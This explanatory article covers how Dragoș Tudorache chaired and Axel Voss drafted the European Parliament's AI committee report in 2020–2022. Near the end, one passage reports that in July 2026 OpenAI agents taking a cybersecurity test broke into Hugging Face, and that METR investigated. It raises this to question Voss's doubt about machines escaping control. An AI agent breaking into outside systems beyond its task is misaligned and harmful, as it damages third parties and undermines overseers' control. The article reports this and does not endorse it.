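# Dragoș Tudorache and Axel Voss on the European Parliament's Special Committee on AI, 2020–2022

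## Who were Tudorache and Voss, and what powers did they have in the committee?

The European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) sat from September 2020 to March 2022. Its members studied how artificial intelligence would affect the European Union's economy and recommended how the Union should respond, but they could not make law. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired the committee. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and negotiates its text.

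The AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence, originated outside the committee. The European Commission (the EU's executive) proposed it in April 2021, while the committee was still sitting, and Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024. The act takes a risk-based approach, regulating an AI system according to the harm its use could do rather than the technology behind it. It bans a few uses and places the heaviest duties on high-risk ones. Tudorache later led Parliament's work on the act with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who also sat on AIDA.

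### How the committee came about

According to *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*, an early 2020 report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, Parliament's Secretary-General, Klaus Welle, and a former President of Parliament, Antonio Tajani, championed the idea of a special committee on AI. Tajani had earlier wanted a working group on digital issues. Manfred Weber, who chaired the largest political group, took up the idea and pressed for a committee on cancer as well. The leaders of the three most powerful groups then struck a bargain to create three special committees, on AI, cancer and disinformation.

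A special committee is a temporary body that studies a subject and makes recommendations. A Parliament spokesman confirmed in The Parliament Magazine's *The names of the MEPs who will sit on the European Parliament's new committees* that special committees "cannot adopt legislative texts". Standing committees do that, including those on civil liberties (LIBE), the internal market (IMCO) and legal affairs (JURI).

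Parliament approved the AI committee in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave the committee three tasks: to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, to investigate the challenges of deploying AI and its contribution to growth, and to analyse the strategies of countries outside the Union. The first task covered a long list of fields, from skills, employment and health to tourism, defence and e-government, but the list did not include policing, surveillance or civil liberties. At the end, the committee had to give the standing committees an evaluation with common EU objectives for the medium and long term, and a roadmap of the major steps towards them. It started from a set of Commission papers, including the February 2020 White Paper on AI, which outlined the Commission's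 plans for regulation.

The committee had 33 members and a term of 12 months. Under the rules of procedure then in force (European Parliament, 2020), a special committee could sit for longer only if Parliament extended its term before it ran out. AIDA first met on 23 September 2020, and its mandate ended on 23 March 2022, according to the minutes of its final vote (European Parliament, 2022), so Parliament must have extended the term by six months. The extension gave members about eleven months to work after the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, instead of about five.

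### What a chair and a rapporteur can do

As chair, Tudorache convened the committee, ran its meetings, proposed an agenda for members to adopt, gave them the floor and spoke for the committee in public. Guests were also invited in his name. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal Réunion du 26 octobre 2020* (2020) lists two officials of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, under the heading "At the invitation of the Chair", but this is a stock phrase and doesn't show that he chose them himself. Each political group has a coordinator in each committee. Agence Europe's *Overview of political group coordinators by committee* explained that the coordinators prepare a committee's decisions on procedure and on the appointment of rapporteurs, so a chair who wants a hearing on some subject needs their support. The chair can also draw attention to a question, but someone else writes the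 committee's text on it.

Voss was AIDA's rapporteur. A rapporteur writes the first draft of a report, which the committee then amends and votes on. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The Parliamentary Committees* describes this procedure for legislation, and it works much the same way for other reports. Every other political group can appoint a shadow rapporteur to negotiate the report on its behalf. Before the vote, members table amendments, often hundreds of them and many in conflict, and the rapporteur and the shadows try to merge these into compromise amendments that a majority can accept. The rapporteur has an advantage because everyone else starts from his wording, but he has only one vote, like any other member.

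How much a rapporteur must compromise depends on the size of his political group. These groups are alliances of like-minded national parties, and they share out committee seats roughly in proportion to their strength in Parliament. Voss belonged to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, with 187 of Parliament's 705 members. That share, a little over a quarter, amounted to about nine seats in a committee of 33, so the EPP could not pass anything on its own votes. Tudorache belonged to the liberal group, Renew Europe. It was third in size, behind the EPP and the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and so was well placed to take a position between them.

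AIDA's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* was an own-initiative report, which states the European Parliament's view on a subject but binds nobody. In the EU, normally only the Commission can propose a law. Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then amend and adopt it. Parliament also has a somewhat stronger instrument than an own-initiative report. Under Article 225 of the EU's governing treaty, it can formally ask the Commission for a proposal and attach a draft, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. Voss had already used that instrument in another committee before he began writing for AIDA.

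### Tudorache before the committee

Before entering Parliament, Tudorache worked in courts, ministries and the Commission. According to a biography from the 2B Security Forum, a Romanian security conference, he began his career as a judge in Romania in 1997. From 2000 to 2005 he built and led legal departments for the Kosovo missions of the United Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. He then worked on justice and anti-corruption at the Commission's office in Romania while the country prepared to join the EU, and afterwards became a Commission official.

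Part of that job was managing computing projects, including the Schengen Information System and the Visa Information System, the shared databases that European police, border guards and consulates consult, and the founding of eu-LISA, the agency that operates them. During the migration crisis he led the coordination and strategy unit in the Commission's home affairs department. Between 2015 and 2017 he served in the Romanian government of Dacian Cioloș, first as head of the prime minister's chancellery, then as minister for communications and the digital society, and as interior minister from September 2016 to January 2017. He won his seat in the European Parliament in 2019.

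So he knew how states use large information systems, and he had briefly held a digital portfolio. But his record on AI itself before September 2020 looks thin. Parliament voted on three AI reports in October 2020, all of them in preparation before AIDA first met, and Tudorache wrote none of them. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* lists the rapporteurs: Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the S&D, on ethics; Voss on liability; and Stéphane Séjourné, a French member of Tudorache's own group, Renew Europe, on intellectual property. The conference biography, which dates from after Tudorache had taken on the AI Act, also mentions no AI file of his earlier than AIDA. He may still have played a smaller part, such as negotiating as a shadow rapporteur or tabling amendments, which neither source would show.

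### Voss before the committee

Voss, born in 1963, entered Parliament in 2009, ten years before Tudorache. He studied law and practised as a lawyer from 1994. He also advised citizens at the Commission's office in Germany until 2000, then taught European studies at a university of applied sciences until 2009, and chaired the Bonn branch of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), according to *Axel Voss*, a profile by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF.

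Voss specialised in digital law almost from the start of his time in Parliament. He concentrated on data protection in his first term and became rapporteur for the reform of EU copyright law in his second, according to a biography in the OECD's *Axel Voss*. The reform produced the 2019 copyright directive, best known for making large sharing platforms liable for protected works that their users upload. A profile by DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, says he also negotiated for the EPP on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines pass to the authorities. The profile wrongly calls him Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, a post that Tudorache and Benifei held.

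By 2020 Voss was the EPP's spokesman on legal affairs, and AI had become one of his subjects. He tabled 23 amendments to Séjourné's report on AI and intellectual property. Parltrack, a site that tracks members' work, lists them in *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2015(INI)*. One amendment concerned a passage on making the Union the world leader in AI while safeguarding its "digital and industrial sovereignty".

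Voss's main AI file was liability, or who pays when an AI system hurts someone. Voss (2020) set out the first version on 4 May 2020 in *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, and the title page lists him as rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee. Parliament also credited the initiative to him in its press release after the vote, which is preserved in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Parliament leads the way on first set of EU rules*.

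### The liability resolution of October 2020

The resolution is the best evidence of how Voss thought about AI before AIDA. Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to a summary of the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Members asked the Commission under Article 225 to propose a regulation, and attached a draft.

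The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) addressed the difficulty of proving fault when an AI system causes harm. If a delivery drone falls on a passer-by, for example, the victim has no contract with anyone, may not have known the drone was there, and would ordinarily have to show that somebody was at fault. That can be very expensive or impossible when the system is opaque, connected to other systems and partly autonomous. The members proposed to hold the operator liable instead, reasoning that an operator controls a risk much as a car's owner does. They defined a frontend operator as one who has some control over the risk and also benefits from the system's operation, which in the drone case is presumably the delivery company. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. Producers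 would in general stay under the existing law on defective products, which the members wanted the Commission to update.

An operator's liability would depend on the type of system. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful or the system had acted on its own. Their only defence would be force majeure. "High risk" meant a significant potential for an autonomously operating system to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". An annex would list every high-risk system, the Commission would review the list at least every six months, and operators of these systems would have to carry insurance.

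The operator of any other system would be liable only for fault, but the law would presume fault unless the operator showed that he had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. If a hacker had interfered with the system and could not be traced or could not pay, the operator would have to pay instead.

The draft had limits that favoured business. The strict regime capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a provable economic loss. Each cap applied to the total paid to everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If a drone injured four people and each lost €1 million, they would get €500,000 each. Members also wrote that there should be "no over-regulation", and that the advantages of AI would far outweigh the disadvantages. They saw no need to give AI systems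 legal personality.

Much of this goes back to Voss's own draft. When he presented it in May, he called for strict liability for high-risk systems, a list of them in law that the Commission would keep up to date, and a committee of experts to help, according to the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020). He also warned against overregulation. All four points are in the text that Parliament adopted. Before the vote he told members that "our economic survival is at stake", as Agence Europe reported. The debate was about compensating accident victims, but he saw liability rules partly as a way to get companies to invest.

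The majority of 626 votes is less impressive because the text was non-binding, which made it easier to support, and the members themselves conceded that high-risk technology of this kind was "still very rare". Still, Voss had taken an AI text through Parliament from first draft to final vote, and had built it around levels of risk half a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### How each man got his post

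Pilar del Castillo Vera, a Spanish member, temporarily chaired AIDA's first meeting on 23 September 2020. The European Parliament's *Procès verbal Réunion du 23 septembre 2020* (2020) shows that members then elected Tudorache as chair and four vice-chairs, all by acclamation. The European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work* lists the vice-chairs in order: Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of Finland (S&D), Geoffroy Didier of France (EPP), Edina Tóth of Hungary (EPP) and Birgit Sippel of Germany (S&D).

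The committee elected Tudorache by acclamation, without counting votes, so the result does not show how much support he had. Political groups normally divide such posts among themselves beforehand. The attendance list shows that García del Blanco, Voss and Séjourné, who wrote all three of that autumn's AI reports, were present as ordinary members.

Voss held no office in the committee at that point. He was not his group's coordinator, because the EPP Group (2020) had given that job to Eva Maydell two weeks earlier, with Riho Terras as her deputy. The minutes of the meetings in September, October and November 2020 contain no decision to make him rapporteur. The European Parliament's *Procès verbal Réunion du 9 novembre 2020* (2020) lists him as a member, but this is weak evidence that he was not yet rapporteur, because the attendance lists put him among the members even after he became rapporteur.

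Voss was certainly rapporteur by 14 January 2021. The European Parliament's *Procès verbal Réunion du 14 janvier 2021* (2021) records that he gave opening and closing remarks as "rapporteur pour la commission AIDA" at a hearing with four academics that day, while Tudorache opened the meeting and then left Tóth to preside. The shadow rapporteurs were probably in place by then too. In *Global challenges of AI, a perspective from AIDA*, Marcus Scheuren, an official in the committee's secretariat, later circulated a link to a list of AIDA's coordinators, rapporteur and shadows, whose file name is dated 18 January 2021. The exact day of Voss's appointment remains uncertain. Group coordinators usually choose a rapporteur by agreement, and with a liberal already in the chair, it would have been natural for the largest group to claim the report.

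## How did Tudorache run the committee, and what did he say about AI?

Tudorache announced his priorities on 23 September 2020, the day the committee elected him. In a European Parliament press release, he put citizens' wellbeing first, which he said included both protecting people's rights against bias and discrimination and helping business to thrive. He also wanted the committee to take up "AI diplomacy", with the EU promoting its approach to AI abroad together with countries that share its values. Finally, he wanted members to look beyond regulation and work on a medium- and long-term plan.

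The mandate already required some of this, including a roadmap and a study of growth. But it only required members to analyse other countries' strategies, which falls well short of diplomacy. The European Parliament's summary of the mandate doesn't mention bias or discrimination, although the Commission's White Paper covered both. So rights and diplomacy seem most likely to be Tudorache's own additions.

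From the beginning, Tudorache's group, Renew Europe, wanted the committee to cover digital affairs more broadly, while the Socialists and Democrats wanted it to deal with AI alone, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*. The final name, "artificial intelligence in a digital age", looks like a compromise. The three groups that made the deal on special committees also planned to share out the chairs, which helps explain Tudorache's election.

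### The interview of October 2020

Two weeks after his election, Tudorache gave a much fuller account of his views in *Europe too ‘defeatist’ on artificial intelligence* (2020), an interview with Science|Business, a news service that covers research policy. He conceded that Europe was well behind in AI investment but thought it could still catch up. Governments were then negotiating the EU's next seven-year budget, and his message to them was that "ambition without money doesn't work".

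He was just as worried about talent. Europe had good mathematics schools, he said, but was losing their graduates, mostly to the United States, and had no good way of attracting skilled people from elsewhere. Reform of the blue card, the EU's visa for skilled workers, had been stuck for years because, in his view, European politicians were too obsessed with migration. He admired the Canadian government for putting up billboards in Silicon Valley that offered AI specialists easier visas. He also wanted research centres prestigious enough to make people consider moving to Europe.

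The word "defeatist" in the headline referred to a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. She had said that Europe had missed the wave of personal data on which Google and Facebook grew, and many in Brussels concluded that Europe should concentrate on industrial data instead. Tudorache disagreed, arguing that people produce new personal data every second, so Europe could still catch the next wave. He also argued that taxing the American companies was no substitute for building European ones. He left open the question of how Europe should manage all that data.

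Tudorache was more cautious about regulation. He compared lawmaking for AI to building a rocket stage by stage, and said the EU should not rush to legislate on every aspect of a young technology. He wanted a "risk register" of AI applications, with rules that varied by risk.

When asked what he considered risky, Tudorache named decisions on medical treatment, credit and insurance ratings, and "anything that involves the rights of individuals". Read literally, that last category would include an online shop's recommendations, because they use personal data, and the register would then do little to separate risky systems from the rest. He was probably speaking loosely, but he was inclined to define high risk broadly and to keep a human involved in any high-risk decision.

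Earlier in 2020 the Commission had considered a ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public places, but dropped the idea. Tudorache said he was "not excluding a ban" and that the technology belonged "on the top shelf of risk", but added that some uses did not intrude on the general population. He was firmer on weapons, saying that a machine should not take decisions without any human control. This was a safe position, since Parliament had already called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018.

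He also suspected that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had hurt European business. He thought it had hurt small firms most, because compliance costs them proportionately more. He presented this as an instinct and said he still needed to see figures.

### Did AI law come faster than the GDPR?

In the same interview, Tudorache predicted that AI legislation would be "much faster than GDPR" and that the first wave would be less complex. The GDPR took around nine years to become law, according to Science|Business.

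The nine years for the GDPR must include a long period of preparation, because the legislative stage took four years and three months, from the Commission's formal proposal in January 2012 to the final regulation of 27 April 2016. The same stage for the AI Act was about a year shorter. It took a little under three years and two months, from the proposal of 21 April 2021 to the final text of 13 June 2024. The gap is wider if preparation is included, since the AI Act took about six years from the Commission's first communication on AI in April 2018, compared with nine for the GDPR.

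He was right that it would be faster, though "much faster" was somewhat overstated. He was wrong about complexity, at least by the crude measure of length. The GDPR has 99 articles and no annexes, while the AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes.

### Hearings and working papers

At the committee's first working meeting, in late October 2020, members discussed forthcoming proposals on AI and data with Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, according to the minutes (European Parliament, 2020). On 9 November they heard Thomas Jarzombek, the German economy ministry's delegate for the digital economy and start-ups, according to the European Parliament's minutes. In January 2021 they consulted academics from the European University Institute in Florence on how to regulate AI, a session that Hanspach and Sanchez del Villar Santamaría (2021) wrote up as a policy brief.

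From then on, the committee did most of its work through hearings with two panels of experts, often held jointly with another committee. After a hearing, its staff published a working paper. A typical paper summarised what the experts had said, and each political group could add a short statement. Members did not negotiate these papers or vote on them line by line, so they are better evidence of what the committee heard than of what it believed.

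Voss's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) listed six working papers, dated February to June 2021. Others included the European Parliament's *AI, Agriculture and Food Security* (2021) and *AI and the Data Strategy* (2021). Most of the papers' subjects followed from the committee's mandate.

| Subject | Working paper | Basis in the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Health | February 2021 | Health |
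| Green Deal | March 2021 | Environment and energy |
| External policy | March 2021 | Defence; strategies of other countries |
| Competitiveness | May 2021 | Business value and economic growth |
| Democracy | June 2021 | None stated |
| Labour market | June 2021 | Employment and skills |
| Agriculture | June 2021 | Agriculture |
| Data strategy | November 2021 | The Commission's data strategy, a starting paper |

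Democracy stands out among the six case studies in the final report from the European Parliament (2022) because nothing in the mandate required a hearing on it. Agriculture was in the mandate and had its own hearing, but got no case study. Democracy suited Tudorache's interest in rights, but the minutes don't show whether he proposed it. They record only who presided and who spoke, and the group coordinators also prepared decisions about subjects.

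Under Tudorache, AIDA regularly held joint hearings with Parliament's committees on the environment, foreign affairs, employment and agriculture, its subcommittee on defence, and its special committee on disinformation. This was sensible because AIDA could not legislate itself. Pascal Canfin, who chaired the environment committee, said insights from the Green Deal hearing could inform the climate laws then in preparation, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Green Deal* (2021).

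Tudorache did not chair every meeting. Tóth stood in for him in January 2021, and Kumpula-Natri led the data hearing that September, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal, Réunion du 30 septembre 2021* (2021).

### What the experts told him

The committee invited people who disagreed with its chair. At the Green Deal hearing on 27 January 2021, Tudorache called global warming an existential threat and said that, with safeguards, AI could be "a global solution to global problems". He expected it to make cities, farms and energy use more efficient and to improve climate predictions. A Commission official supported this view with an estimate that digital technologies could cut ten times more emissions than they cause. But Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre said that knowledge of AI's climate benefits was "highly limited" and that existing assessments were preliminary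 and at times too optimistic.

The agriculture hearing in June went much the same way. Tudorache said that AI would help farmers use land and other resources more efficiently and would shorten supply chains. Rian Wanstreet, a researcher at the University of Washington, replied in effect that AI was the wrong technology to rely on. Wanstreet argued that it would expose the food supply to ransomware and other attacks, and that its energy use might cancel out any environmental gain.

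At the democracy hearing of 15 April 2021, Tudorache said that AI-powered attacks on democracy could be worse than conventional ones, and that the EU should reflect this in its defence policy and its cooperation with NATO. He also wanted better education against disinformation. But Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, then told members that domestic rather than foreign actors conducted the vast majority of online disinformation and political interference. If Stamos was right, defence policy and NATO could deal with only a small part of the problem. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University cited surveys in 20 member states in which 38% of respondents, the largest share, were most concerned about false information from their own governments, politicians or parties. Both accounts are in the European Parliament's *AI and the Future of Democracy* (2021).

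The experts' views on small firms were closer to Tudorache's. The European Parliament's *AI and Competitiveness* (2021), which summarises the hearing of 23 March, includes the argument that over-regulation hurts start-ups more than large companies, which adapt more easily. But it contains none of the figures Tudorache had said he needed. It also includes the argument for regulation that companies will not risk their research budgets until they know the rules.

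### AI diplomacy in practice

Tudorache saw AI diplomacy mainly as a matter of relations with the United States. On 1 and 4 March 2021 the committee held a joint hearing on foreign policy and defence. The speakers included Robin Kelly, a Democratic member of the US Congress, NATO's deputy secretary general and United Nations officials, according to the European Parliament's *The External Policy Dimensions of AI* (2021). In a statement, Tudorache called for a stronger "digital transatlantic partnership". In a longer version, published in European Interest's *MEPs discuss the external policy dimension of AI*, he added that European cybersecurity and defence systems must be able to work with NATO's.

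On 23 April, members discussed quantum computing with Parliament's delegation for relations with the US at an event that Tudorache helped to open, according to the European Parliament's minutes, *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 23 april 2021* (2021). Parliament's agenda for 3 June, *Förslag till föredragningslista* (2021), lists a discussion with the AI task force of the US House of Representatives about priorities and ways for the two parliaments to cooperate.

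From 1 to 4 November 2021, Tudorache led six members to Washington, where they discussed AI and the Trade and Technology Council, a forum the EU and the US had launched in September. In *Delegation of MEPs to Washington reiterate need for human-centric regulation*, the Agence Europe reporter Thomas Mangin quoted Tudorache as saying that the group had concentrated on finding "areas of potential regulatory convergence". He regarded common AI standards as a central part of the council's work, according to Table.Media's *AIDA chairman sees opportunities in TTC for common AI standards* (2021). Neither account mentions a concrete agreement, and a parliamentary delegation had no power to make one.

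The Commission had published its proposal for the AI Act more than six months before the Washington trip. At the data hearing on 30 September, Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish EPP member, regretted that the EU had not coordinated with the Americans before drafting its law. According to Mangin's *Artificial intelligence and data strategy, MEPs discuss international cooperation*, Ibán García del Blanco replied that the EU was not subordinate to the US and should not wait for anyone. Tudorache took a position between the two, that Europe should write its own rules and then try to bring its allies along.

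He pursued a similar aim inside the EU. On 8 November the committee met members of national parliaments. The programme in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Decade* (2021) lists speakers from the Slovenian, French and Czech chambers, and Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president. Tudorache welcomed the digital committees that many national parliaments had set up and said the EU had to coordinate its digital policies to count as a geopolitical actor, according to IEU Monitoring, a site that republishes press releases on EU affairs.

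### How his views developed

As chair, Tudorache repeatedly stressed competitiveness. At the March 2021 hearing on competitiveness, he predicted that the digital revolution would change the global order and produce new "digital superpowers", whatever a country's position at the time. He wanted European start-ups to grow into giants and told members to think from the companies' perspective, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*. In November he still said that the world would belong to those who stayed competitive.

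Between 2020 and 2022, Tudorache changed his emphasis when explaining what would make Europe competitive. In October 2020 he talked mostly about money and talent, and warned against hurrying into regulation. After the committee's final vote on 22 March 2022, he said that Europe's future digital competitiveness depended on the rules it was then making, and that those rules had to reflect democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights (IEU Monitoring, 2022). By then he was one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, so he had good reason to stress the value of rules. The two positions are compatible, since he had always wanted some regulation.

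Tudorache's language on prohibited uses also became firmer. In 2020 he had only declined to rule out a ban on facial recognition. At the democracy hearing in April 2021, six days before the Commission published its proposal, he said that the EU must not allow mass surveillance, mass social scoring by the state, or discrimination. This did not fully settle whether he would support a ban on facial recognition, because one can oppose mass surveillance and still let the police search a crowd for one suspect.

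Tudorache's concern about bias hardly changed. He had raised it on his first day, and on 30 November 2021 he told the committee that society had always been full of prejudice and that Europe should not reproduce it in the digital world. "We have the chance to do it right", he said, according to Mangin's *MEP Dragoş Tudorache warns of impact of social bias*. His statement gave little detail on method, though the meeting went on to cover algorithmic accountability and data governance.

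On foreign policy, he looked to the same allies throughout but grew more urgent. In 2020 he said mildly that Europe would not soon "see eye to eye with China" on individual rights. By April 2021 he wanted an "alliance of digital democracies" that could set rules and red lines worldwide. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, he described digital rules as part of an increasingly deadly struggle between authoritarianism and democracy.

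### Where he differed from Voss

The two men agreed on a lot. Both thought Europe was falling behind, wanted AI regulated according to risk, and voted for the final report. They also briefed the press together on 9 November 2021, the day Voss presented his draft, according to an announcement on IEU Monitoring.

Tudorache and Voss differed most clearly on how much of AI was risky. Voss wrote in his draft that the vast majority of AI systems in use were almost or completely free of risk, and that only a very small number of uses required regulatory action. In October 2020, Tudorache put far more in the high-risk category, including health, credit, insurance and anything that affected individual rights.

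Their tone differed too. Voss warned in his draft that the EU could become a "digital colony" of China, the US and other states, while Tudorache complained about defeatism and said Europe could catch up if it woke up in time. In their statements after the final vote, Voss asked for room to innovate, maximum investment and a single digital market, while Tudorache talked about values and geopolitics. This last contrast is weak evidence of a difference, because the statements were short quotations for a press release and Voss also mentioned fundamental rights in his.

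### Criticism

None of the party reactions that IEU Monitoring collected after the final vote criticised Tudorache's chairmanship. The harshest reaction came from Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian member who negotiated for the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. He called the report a missed opportunity and said its message on competitiveness had disappeared in "compromises that have no clear direction". Svenja Hahn, Renew Europe's coordinator, called the report "an impressive achievement", though she belonged to Tudorache's own group and had helped steer the committee.

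## What did Voss want the report to say, and what did other members change?

Voss presented his draft to the committee on 9 November 2021. He argued that Europe was losing a global technology race, that nearly all AI was harmless, and that lawmakers should regulate only the few dangerous uses and leave companies room for the rest. Over the next four months, the other groups made him tone down the first claim, qualify the second and give up much of the third, but they largely kept his favourable view of AI.

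### The draft of November 2021

Voss told the committee that without action "we run the risk that EU values will be marginalised", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*. He pointed to the investments that China and the US had already made.

In the draft, Voss concluded that the EU trailed the US and China "in virtually every category". Only eight of the world's top 200 digital companies were based in the EU, and only 7% of EU companies used AI. Private investors had put €3.4 billion into European AI in 2018, compared with €31 billion in the US and €21 billion in China. He reasoned that high wages and generous welfare depended on competing with the rest of the world, so Europeans would eventually lose both if they fell behind in AI.

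Voss's own numbers don't quite support his claim that the EU was behind in "virtually every category". He counted four EU companies and three Chinese ones among the 100 leading AI companies, and he gave the EU 22% of new AI companies, twice China's share. His case was stronger on money. He also put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at €11 billion and compared it to China's GDP, so he must have meant trillion. The committee corrected the error, changed "virtually every category" to "many categories" and dropped the comparison of company numbers with China.

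Parliament limits the length of such drafts, and Voss had more recommendations than would fit. On the day of the presentation, he published a longer version on his website, with the missing paragraphs in yellow, and announced that he would table them as amendments to his own report on 6 December.

In the longer version, which is the better guide to what he wanted, Voss proposed a European stock exchange modelled on NASDAQ, a digital euro, an EU cyber defence agency with executive powers and AI-based digital voting. None of these reached the final report. He also wanted the EU to cut the number of new laws drastically, but the committee only asked the Commission to look at existing laws before proposing more. The final report kept some of his less dramatic ideas, including a ten-year industrial strategy for AI and a transatlantic working group.

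### The negotiation

The Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that progressive groups found the draft's overall narrative too focused on an international contest in which the EU was inevitably falling behind.

When the committee debated the report on 10 February 2022, negotiators had completed only the first chapter and parts of the second, such as health, according to Mangin in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report*. The final vote was due on 22 March, just under six weeks later. Voss told members that the same subjects kept dividing them: data protection and the GDPR, geopolitics, data generated by AI, and whether to mention China by name. "Time is short and there is pressure to compromise", he said, and he credited the Liberals with making an effort.

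Brando Benifei, speaking for the Socialists and Democrats, welcomed the changes to the first chapter but said a lot of work remained on issues that mattered to his group. He wanted the report to keep a human-centred approach. Pernando Barrena, a Spanish member of The Left, thought the report still lacked safeguards for democracy, while Geert Bourgeois of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) worried that new rules would burden small companies.

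Andrus Ansip, an Estonian who was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur, took a position between theirs. Mangin reported that Ansip wanted the committee to be "positive about AI", which suited Voss. But he also wanted it to leave out police use of AI, because Parliament would have to debate that later anyway.

The Greens cared a lot about market power. After the committee vote, Damian Boeselager told Bertuzzi that the group had secured strong language on access to data for researchers, start-ups and small companies. He did not want the concentration in today's data economy to spread to AI. Members warned about this in both the introduction and the conclusion of the final text. Voss had made a similar point about large technology companies in his draft, but only in the chapter on competitiveness.

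Voss could perhaps have passed the report without the left, but he would have needed every vote from his own EPP, Renew and the ECR, and Renew did not agree with him on everything. Of the 33 members who cast a final vote, nine belonged to the EPP, five to Renew and three to the ECR, which makes 17, a majority of one. The EPP, Renew and the Socialists together had 20.

### From "digital colony" to rules set by others

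In paragraph 6 of the draft, Voss called the technology race "a fight for survival" and warned that the EU could become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". Bertuzzi later described this as a warning about China, but Voss had also named the US.

The committee removed both phrases. In the final report, which the European Parliament published in April 2022, members warned instead that the EU would have to "follow rules and standards set by others". They otherwise kept most of Voss's sentence, including his condition that the EU must act "swiftly and courageously" and most of his list of what it stood to lose. The new wording is less dramatic and more precise, because a country that follows foreign technical standards loses influence and probably some money, but not its independence.

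Members similarly changed the "tech race" to a "global competition" elsewhere in the report, and an "existential threat to our democracy and prosperity" to a challenge to political stability and economic competitiveness.

Voss mostly succeeded in having the report criticise China by name. Members still wrote that China was exporting its surveillance practices, social scoring and censorship through AI partnerships, and that its work on technical standards posed a challenge for the EU. But they removed a passage in which Voss had accused Russia and China of developing lethal weapons without human oversight and "with little regard for the risk to humanity", and the final report mentions only "some countries" there.

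### How much AI is risky?

In paragraph 14, Voss wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems in use were "almost or even completely risk-free" and that only "a very small number" of uses were risky enough to need regulation. The committee kept his examples of harmless AI, such as automatic translation and factory robots, but wrote that "the majority" of systems were "low-risk" and that "some" uses were risky.

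These edits matter because Voss was arguing for little legislation on the grounds that most AI systems are harmless. That doesn't follow, because a single kind of system, such as one that screens job applications, can affect millions of people even if thousands of other kinds do no harm.

In paragraph 13 Voss discussed general AI, a system that could handle most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. He wrote that many fears about AI, including the fear of machines that "could even break free from human control", rested on these "hypothetical concepts". He saw "significant doubts" about whether such systems were possible with existing technologies and scientific laws.

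The committee cut the word "significant". It deleted the passage about machines escaping control and wrote only of machines outperforming people in many areas. It also added that legislators had to address the harm AI was already doing, such as racial and sex discrimination.

In both versions, members described AI as "narrow" or "weak" and able to solve only specialised tasks such as chess. That description is now out of date. As of December 2026, general-purpose models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Voss doubted that anyone could build general AI or a superintelligence. Events have not strictly refuted him, because people still disagree about what counts as general AI and nobody has demonstrated a superintelligence, but his doubt is now much harder to defend.

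Machines escaping control is no longer just hypothetical either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the independent evaluator METR published an investigation the next month. In fairness, Voss was writing a year before ChatGPT came out. The other members did no better, since they deleted the passage on loss of control instead of taking it more seriously.

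### Rules for companies

Voss wanted the law to apply only to high-risk AI. In paragraph 108 he wrote that regulation should depend "solely" on the risk of a particular use, and that businesses "should self-regulate" low-risk AI. He feared that heavy obligations would make AI companies unprofitable before anyone knew whether their products would work.

The committee kept Voss's distinction between high and low risk but dropped self-regulation for low-risk uses, writing that these may in many cases need transparency rules for consumers. Voss's version would have let a shop with a simple chatbot decide whether to tell customers they were talking to a machine, while under the committee's version the law might require it. Members also changed "not" to "not always" in his claim that "it is not AI as a technology that should be regulated", which left room for rules on the technology itself. The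 European Parliament's summary of the resolution adopted in plenary has the same wording.

Voss proposed in paragraph 110 to exempt dealings between businesses. He argued that companies can settle liability faster and more cheaply by contract than through legislation, and that new legal duties fall hardest on small firms and start-ups. The committee accepted his point about contracts but removed the exemption. Members pointed out that a small firm may need legal protection from a dominant supplier that can lock it in. Another problem with the exemption is that the people an AI system harms are often not party to the contract. When an employer buys recruitment software from another business, for example, the applicants bear the risk.

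Voss did better on liability, the subject he knew best. Members again backed the main rules of his 2020 resolution.

### Facial recognition

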